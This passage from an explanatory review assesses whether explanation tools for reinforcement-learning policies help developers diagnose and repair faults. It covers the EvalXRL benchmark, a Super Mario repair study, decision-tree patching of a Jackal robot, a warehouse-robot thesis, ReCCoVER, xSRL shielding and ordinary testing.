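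Developers might do better or worse than the participants. They know what the policy receives, how they wrote the reward and which situations the simulator contains, so they could rule out many explanations at once. They can also retrain the policy or inspect the code around it, which none of the participants could do. But they have expectations about their own robot, and may accept an answer too quickly because it matches them. The experiments can't settle this, because the participants were outsiders with no such expectations.

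No study used a physical robot either. The closest tasks were the simulated car and the box-carrying robot on a grid. In both, the software had exact positions for everything, so a phantom lidar point or camera glare couldn't mislead the policy. The *Space Invaders* and *Ms. Pac-Man* agents worked from images, but simple ones in which the same few objects keep appearing. These experiments therefore provide almost no evidence on whether people can tell a sensor fault from a learned cue, which is the first thing the corridor robot's developer needs to know.

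These studies also leave out the possibility that nothing is wrong. Olson and colleagues told participants that one of the two agents had a malfunction, and Amitai and colleagues told theirs that a trigger existed. Neither study included a trial with only sound policies, so neither could measure how often an explanation leads people to report a fault that isn't there. The corridor robot's developer would risk this error whenever the robot had stopped for a good reason, such as when the camera had picked up a person's feet below the lidar.

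## Do explanations lead to working repairs and uncover faults nobody planted?

A developer who recognises a fault still has to repair it and check that the robot now works better. Researchers have tested this step much less than recognition. In *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) propose a benchmark, EvalXRL, to measure it directly. They would hand over a broken policy and an explanation tool, ask for a repair, and score the repaired policy. They have no results yet, but the design is useful because it includes controls that the completed studies lack.

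### A planned test of repairs

The "developer" in EvalXRL is a language model that writes code, such as Claude Opus 4.8. It works without internet access and can read the source code, run experiments, retrain the policy and submit a repair. It can also use the explanation tool repeatedly, changing the settings each time to test a new guess. A separate program, which the model can't alter, runs and scores the repaired policy.

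Rachum and colleagues list nine candidate faults in three simulated tasks. One task is a small grid with large treasures worth 10 points and small ones worth 1. In one of its faults, the discount factor is 0.3 instead of 0.99. A large treasure five steps away is then worth

$$10 \times 0.3^5 \approx 0.02$$

instead of about 9.5, so the policy prefers a small treasure one step away, which is worth 0.3. In a task about cooling a data centre, a temperature sensor reads 5°C too high, or a policy that trained on summer weather has to work in winter. In a traffic-light task, a policy switches the lights back and forth to raise the measured throughput while the queues grow. The corridor robot could have any of these types of fault (a bad sensor, a gap in training or a badly specified reward).

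The repair score compares the policy's performance P after the repair with its performance when broken and when free of the fault:

$$\text{score} = \frac{P_{\text{post}} - P_{\text{broken}}}{P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{broken}}}$$

If the corridor robot completes 90% of its deliveries without the fault and 40% with it, a repair that raises the rate to 80% scores 0.8. If the same language model reaches 75% without any explanation tool, it scores 0.7, and only the difference of 0.1 counts as the tool's contribution. The main score can't fall below 0, but Rachum and colleagues will also report the uncapped value, which would be −0.2 for a repair that lowered deliveries to 30%. They plan at least six runs for each combination of fault and tool.

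In another control condition, the language model receives a plain description of the fault. If it still can't repair the policy, the difficulty lies in the engineering rather than the diagnosis.

Rachum and colleagues expect that some explanations will make repairs worse, because a true statement about a symptom can draw attention away from the cause. For example, "I stop when a bright patch is ahead" might lead the corridor robot's developer to retrain the network and leave the preprocessing script writing zeros. They cite supporting evidence from two tests on language models rather than robot policies. In one, no explanation method beat having no explanation. In the other, tools that scored well on their own often failed to help an automated investigator.

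Even good results from EvalXRL would need checking with people. Language models and people may find different explanations useful, since people can often read a chart more easily than a long list of conditions. Rachum and colleagues suggest comparing the model's verdicts with those of about 12 experienced programmers. The planned tasks include no robots, and the researchers designed the faults. Some faults may be so easy to find in the code that an explanation would add little. For example, a model could immediately spot a discount factor of 0.3 in the training settings.

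### Thirteen people repair a game character

Arzate Cruz and Igarashi asked people to make repairs with a tool that let them pause *Super Mario Bros.*, ask about an action and edit the explanation. The 13 participants were students and university staff without expertise in reinforcement learning, though eight had a background in computer science. The character had trained on the game's original first level. The researchers then built a new level with three situations that made it fail, without planting errors in the policy itself. The character ran into enemies when coins were above it, died when its jump hit a platform overhead, and jumped in circles endlessly when it faced an enemy trapped beside a pipe.

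Twelve of the 13 participants got the character through the level, and the other couldn't stop it from jumping endlessly. Fixing the three faults took about 25 minutes on average. People without special training could make repairs with this tool, but the study doesn't establish that the explanations helped them, because every participant had both the explanations and the editing menus. Someone who sees the character run into an enemy can select "jump right" and "kill an enemy" without asking why it happened.

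The survey doesn't separate the two either. Most participants named the parts about the best action and the goal as the most useful, but they also entered the repair in those menus. Only one named the comparison with the second-best action, which the tool shows in answer to "Why did?". Nine of the 13 preferred to ask only "Why didn't?" questions. When the researchers asked about the comparisons, the most popular part (about 39% of answers) was the description of what would have to differ for the character to take the suggested action. Participants may have got more from these counterfactual states than the single vote for "Why did?" suggests.

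Arzate Cruz and Igarashi also tried an ordinary repair, changing the rewards and training eight new characters, which took 3 to 7 hours each. Two still had all the faults. The other six still ran into enemies below coins but had none of the other faults. From this, the researchers inferred that an inaccurate learned model of the game caused that fault and that badly specified rewards caused the others. They relied on retraining rather than their tool's explanations to identify the causes, and they write that they still need a better way to do so.

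Patching with the tool was much faster than retraining. But the researchers report no test of the patched characters on other levels, so a patch that worked at one point may have caused trouble elsewhere. Participants also fixed some problems they hadn't been asked to fix, though they could have noticed these just by watching the character play.

### Repairing a copy of the policy

In *XAI-N*, Roth, Liang and Manocha (2021) set out to repair several problems, including a robot standing still for no good reason. They used reinforcement learning to train a neural network that steers a wheeled Jackal robot among obstacles and pedestrians. The network receives a coarse lidar grid for the last three time steps, the position of the goal and the robot's previous action. It chooses among six actions, one of which is not to move. They then trained a decision tree to imitate the network, edited the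 tree and let it drive the robot, leaving the network unchanged.

To repair freezing, the software checks every leaf of the tree. If a leaf's action is "stop" and the lidar grids show almost no movement around the robot, the software replaces "stop" with a turn away from the side with more obstacles. In one tree, it changed 30 of 311 leaves, and the share of runs in which the robot froze fell from 28% to 0%. Roth and colleagues measured the 28% in the tree and don't report whether the network it imitates also froze, so the imitation may have introduced the fault they repaired.

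They ran another tree in simulation for 20 episodes to treat oscillation, in which the robot keeps swinging towards and away from an obstacle. The software identified 11 leaves that were in use when the robot oscillated and gave them slower movements.

| Policy | Runs with oscillation | Runs with a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 100% | 0% |
| Tree before the repair | 95% | 67% |
| Tree after the repair | 6% | 4% |

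The repair nearly eliminated the oscillation and greatly reduced the crashes, probably because the robot moved more slowly in awkward places. But the crashes came from imperfect imitation of the original network, which had none. A developer who replaced the network with the repaired tree would get a much smoother path, but the robot would crash in 4% of runs. Another repair, for a simulated character that got in the way of the person it was following, increased the average path length from 9.45 to 17.3.

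Freezing was already a familiar problem in learned navigation, and Roth and colleagues had seen oscillation in some of the original networks. They report the freezing and the obstruction only for the extracted trees. Their software searches for types of fault they defined in advance, so it couldn't have found an unfamiliar one. An ordinary log of speeds and turns would also show freezing and oscillation. The tree is useful because it gives the software specific places to edit, which a neural network doesn't. *LEGIBLE*, a 2025 system by Tappler and colleagues, also combines diagnosis with repair. According to Rachum and colleagues, it raised the total reward on a simulated motorway by up to 273% without retraining.

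The freezing repair doesn't require anyone to know why the robot stopped. On the corridor robot, it would replace the stop before the sunlit patch with a turn, and the developer still wouldn't know whether the camera, the lidar or the policy was at fault. It could also make the robot rotate at a delivery desk where it is supposed to wait, because the rule applies whenever the robot stops with nothing moving nearby. This problem couldn't arise in the navigation task because each run ended when the robot reached its goal. Roth and colleagues demonstrated the approach on a physical Jackal robot, but the figures come from simulation.

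### A warehouse robot that often doesn't speed up

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Risk Mitigation in Human-Robot Collaboration Scenarios*, a master's thesis written with Ericsson, Iucci (2021) comes closest to a developer examining his own robot's policy. A separate navigation module steers a simulated warehouse robot and sets its speed. The learned policy multiplies that speed by one of twelve factors, from 0 (stop) to 1.4. An earlier version of the policy was so cautious that it kept slowing the robot down. Iucci rewrote the reward, trained a new policy and examined it with two explanation tools.

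Iucci used Hayes and Shah's query method with predicates for the robot's speed (slow, medium or fast) and the distance to the nearest obstacle (critical, warning or safe). When he asked for the whole policy, the software printed four sentences. Three described sensible behaviour, such as stopping when an obstacle is in the critical zone. According to the other, the robot keeps the same speed when it is slow and the nearest obstacle is in the safe zone. Iucci noticed that a slow robot with free space around it ought to speed up, and suggested a penalty in the reward for this situation, but he did not test it.

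The query did draw attention to a weakness that nobody had planted. But the software had to count the robot's actions before it could print the sentence, and the counts were more informative:

| Action when slow, with no obstacle near | Share of decisions | Share if the robot picked factors at random |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 5.9% | 8.3% |
| Slow down | 30.3% | 41.7% |
| Keep the same speed | 32.7% | 25.0% |
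| Speed up | 31.1% | 25.0% |

The robot chose "keep the same speed" only 166 more times than "speed up" in 9,959 decisions, so the sentence presents a near tie as a rule. It also leaves out the worse problem that the robot slowed down even further, or stopped, in 36% of these decisions. Iucci collected the log over a couple of days while the robot was still learning, so some of these decisions may come from an immature policy.

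His other tool was reward decomposition, which splits the reward into components and learns a separate Q-value for each. The software compares two actions a₁ and a₂ on every component c:

$$\Delta_c = Q_c(s, a_1) - Q_c(s, a_2)$$

It then looks for the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. Suppose that, for the corridor robot, "stop" is 6 points better than "forward" on collisions, 1 point better on energy, and 3 points worse on lateness. The collision advantage alone outweighs the lateness, so the software reports only collisions. In an empty corridor, the developer would learn from this that the network predicts a collision that can't happen, but not whether the sunlight or a phantom lidar point causes the prediction.

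Iucci defines these differences with Q-values, but his charts appear to show the reward each speed factor would earn immediately. In some charts, the chosen action has a lower total than an alternative, which couldn't happen if the totals were the Q-values the policy used to choose. Such charts show how the reward function scores each action at one moment, not what determined the network's choice.

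Neither tool led Iucci to an error in the reward function, although it is visible in the code in the thesis's appendix. One component should reward the robot for turning away from the nearest obstacle. The code numbers the obstacle's direction from left to right, with values up to 3 for left and above 7 for right. To test for "in the centre", it checks whether the number is above 3 *or* at most 7, where the programmer evidently meant "and". Every number passes this test, so the code for obstacles on the right never runs. Inside the "centre" case, the test for whether the robot is turning contains the same mistake, so the result is always that it isn't turning.

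As printed, the code penalises the robot whenever the nearest obstacle is ahead or on the right, even if the robot is turning away from it. The penalty grows with the chosen speed factor, so this error might have made the robot speed up less often. Only retraining with the corrected code could show whether it did. One of the reward charts shows a large direction penalty counting against a faster action, but Iucci treats the penalty as a genuine drawback of that action. His results and conclusions don't mention the error. A developer could have caught it by calling the reward function with an obstacle on the right and the robot turning left, and checking that the result was positive.

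Iucci credits the two tools with helping him refine the reward over several rounds, and the final policy used a wider range of speeds than the earlier one. But he already knew about the excessive caution, and he didn't compare this process with tuning the reward without the tools. He concludes that researchers still have to work out how to turn an explanation of unwanted behaviour into a repair.

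### Separating features that normally occur together

*ReCCoVER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) looks for causal confusion, where a policy relies on misleading correlations. For example, a robot may have learned to treat bright floors as a sign of glass doors. *Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Gajcin, 2023) explains that earlier methods could detect causal confusion only after performance had dropped, whereas developers could use ReCCoVER before deployment.

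The software selects states in which the expected return is higher than in any state the agent could reach next. These often occur when the agent completes a task or part of one. In each selected state, the software forces one feature to a different value. It keeps the altered state only if the agent has rarely or never been in it, using a novelty score of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where n is the number of times the state appears in the agent's recorded experience. A state that appears 100 times scores 0.1, and the software gives a state that never appears a score of 1.

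The software then runs the policy from the altered state. If the policy fails, it may be confused, or the change may have made the task impossible. To distinguish these cases, the software also trains a network that learns a separate policy for each subset of the features, and runs these policies from the same state. It reports causal confusion if the original policy gets much less reward than one of the others.

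Suppose the corridor robot's policy receives two named features, "bright floor" and "glass door ahead", which nearly always occurred together in training. The software removes the door but leaves the floor bright. The original policy stops, while a policy trained without the brightness feature drives on and completes the delivery. The software would then advise the developer to leave out the brightness feature in this situation.

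This comparison partly tests the suggested repair, because the software suggests it only if the alternative policy does well in the altered state. The alternative might still fail in other states. For example, if the lidar sometimes misses glass, brightness may be the only sign of a door. Gajcin and Dusparic allow for this by recommending different features in different parts of the state space, but a person has to examine the flagged cases and work out where the advice applies.

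In a taxi task and a grid-world traffic task, the method detected states in which agents relied on misleading correlations. Developers don't have to say which correlation they suspect, but the method needs a list of named features. Camera images don't provide one, and each extra feature doubles the number of possible subsets. The method might also never examine the corridor robot's stop, because the expected return is unlikely to peak in an empty stretch of corridor.

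### Forcing the agent to take harmful actions

In *xSRL* (2025), Shefin, Rahman and colleagues look for dangerous situations by overriding the agent's actions. They extend the CAPS policy graph by predicting, for each group of states, how much reward the agent will earn and how likely it is to break a safety rule. Two extra networks trained on the agent's recorded behaviour make these predictions, so the software doesn't need access to the policy's internals.

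The developer uses the graph to find the states with the highest predicted risk. The software then reruns the agent and sometimes replaces its actions in those states with harmful ones from another policy that learned to cause safety violations. In a simulated navigation task, replacing half the actions in the risky states reduced the agent's safety by about 72%.

This test finds places where a wrong action would do a lot of damage, which helps a developer decide where to add protection. But almost any agent would do badly if somebody took control at dangerous moments, so the result doesn't show that the agent's own policy had learned anything wrong. The test therefore hasn't found an unplanted fault in the sense that matters to the corridor robot's developer.

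To protect the agent, Shefin and colleagues add a shield that checks each action before it runs. If the action's predicted risk exceeds a set limit, the shield replaces it with an action from a separate safety policy. They tested three kinds of protected agent under the same attack, and the best was barely affected. This is a proper test of the repair because it repeats the conditions that exposed the problem. However, the best agent's safety policy and the attacking policy come from the same earlier project, and the safety policy had learned to act as differently as possible from an attacker. It might do less well against another kind of attack.

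The shield uses only the risk prediction, so a developer could build it without drawing the graph. It also wouldn't get the corridor robot moving again, because it replaces actions that look too dangerous, and standing still rarely would.

Shefin and colleagues claim in their introduction that the risk predictions have an error of under 33.5%, but in their results this holds for only one of five agents, and the largest error is 62.8%. The graph correctly predicted the original agent's action 63% of the time, and 43% under attack.

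They also showed their explanations to 270 students and online workers, who answered questions about what an agent would do, why, and whether it would succeed. For unprotected agents under attack, people answered 60.4% of questions correctly with either the new graph or the older CAPS graph, so the added risk figures made no overall difference. For protected agents, people did slightly better with the new graph (77.4% against 73.7%). Every group had an explanation, and no participant had to repair anything.

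### What ordinary checks can find

Developers already run robots through prepared scenarios, use software to search for failures, watch reward curves during training and read the code. None of the completed studies described here gave one group these ordinary tools and another group the same tools plus explanations. Ordinary checks could have revealed most of the faults in these studies, but each would have left a question open:

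| Fault | An ordinary check that would reveal it | What the developer would still have to find out |
|---|---|---|
| The game character runs into enemies below coins | Watching it play the level | Why the policy rates running as safe |
| The robot freezes among stationary obstacles | Counting long periods at zero speed | Which part of the policy to change |
| The slow warehouse robot often doesn't speed up | Counting its actions at each speed and distance | Whether the reward or the training is at fault |
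| The reward penalises turns away from obstacles on the right | Calling the reward function with test values | How much this changed the policy |
| The policy relies on a misleading correlation | Testing scenes that contain only one of the two features | Which features it should use instead |

Reward curves are a poor check for rare faults. Suppose the corridor robot stops at a sunlit patch in one of every 200 simulated runs, and each stop lowers its return by 10 points. The average return falls by only 0.05 points, too little to notice on a noisy curve.

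If the developer tests randomly chosen scenarios, there is about a 37% chance that none of the first 200 runs includes a sunlit stop, and it would take 598 runs to reduce that chance to 5%. A failure search can be faster. The software keeps the scenes in which the robot made the least progress, changes them slightly and runs the policy again, much as Remman and Lekkas searched for obstacle layouts. If nearly all the worst scenes contain bright floors, the developer has a good hypothesis without using an explanation tool. Like many explanation methods, the search can find this fault only if the simulator includes sunlight.

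Reading the code is the quickest way to find a script that turns missing lidar readings into zeros. A policy query would present the resulting stops as the policy's behaviour, which could lead the developer to retrain a network that works correctly. Explanation tools have their clearest advantage with learned cues, which are in the network's weights and can't be found by reading the code. Nobody planted the lidar policy's preference for left turns or the CoinRun network's false buzzsaw response, and neither would have been visible in the source code. The researchers who found these faults didn't test a repair.

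Apart from Iucci, nobody in these studies used an explanation tool to debug their own policy in ordinary development. A 2020 survey by Bhatt and colleagues, cited by Rachum and colleagues, found that the main users of explanation tools in deployed machine-learning systems were engineers debugging their models. A convincing study would give such engineers a faulty robot policy with its logs, simulator and source code, and give only half of them an explanation tool. The researchers could then compare how long each group took to produce a repair that worked in scenes the engineers had never seen.
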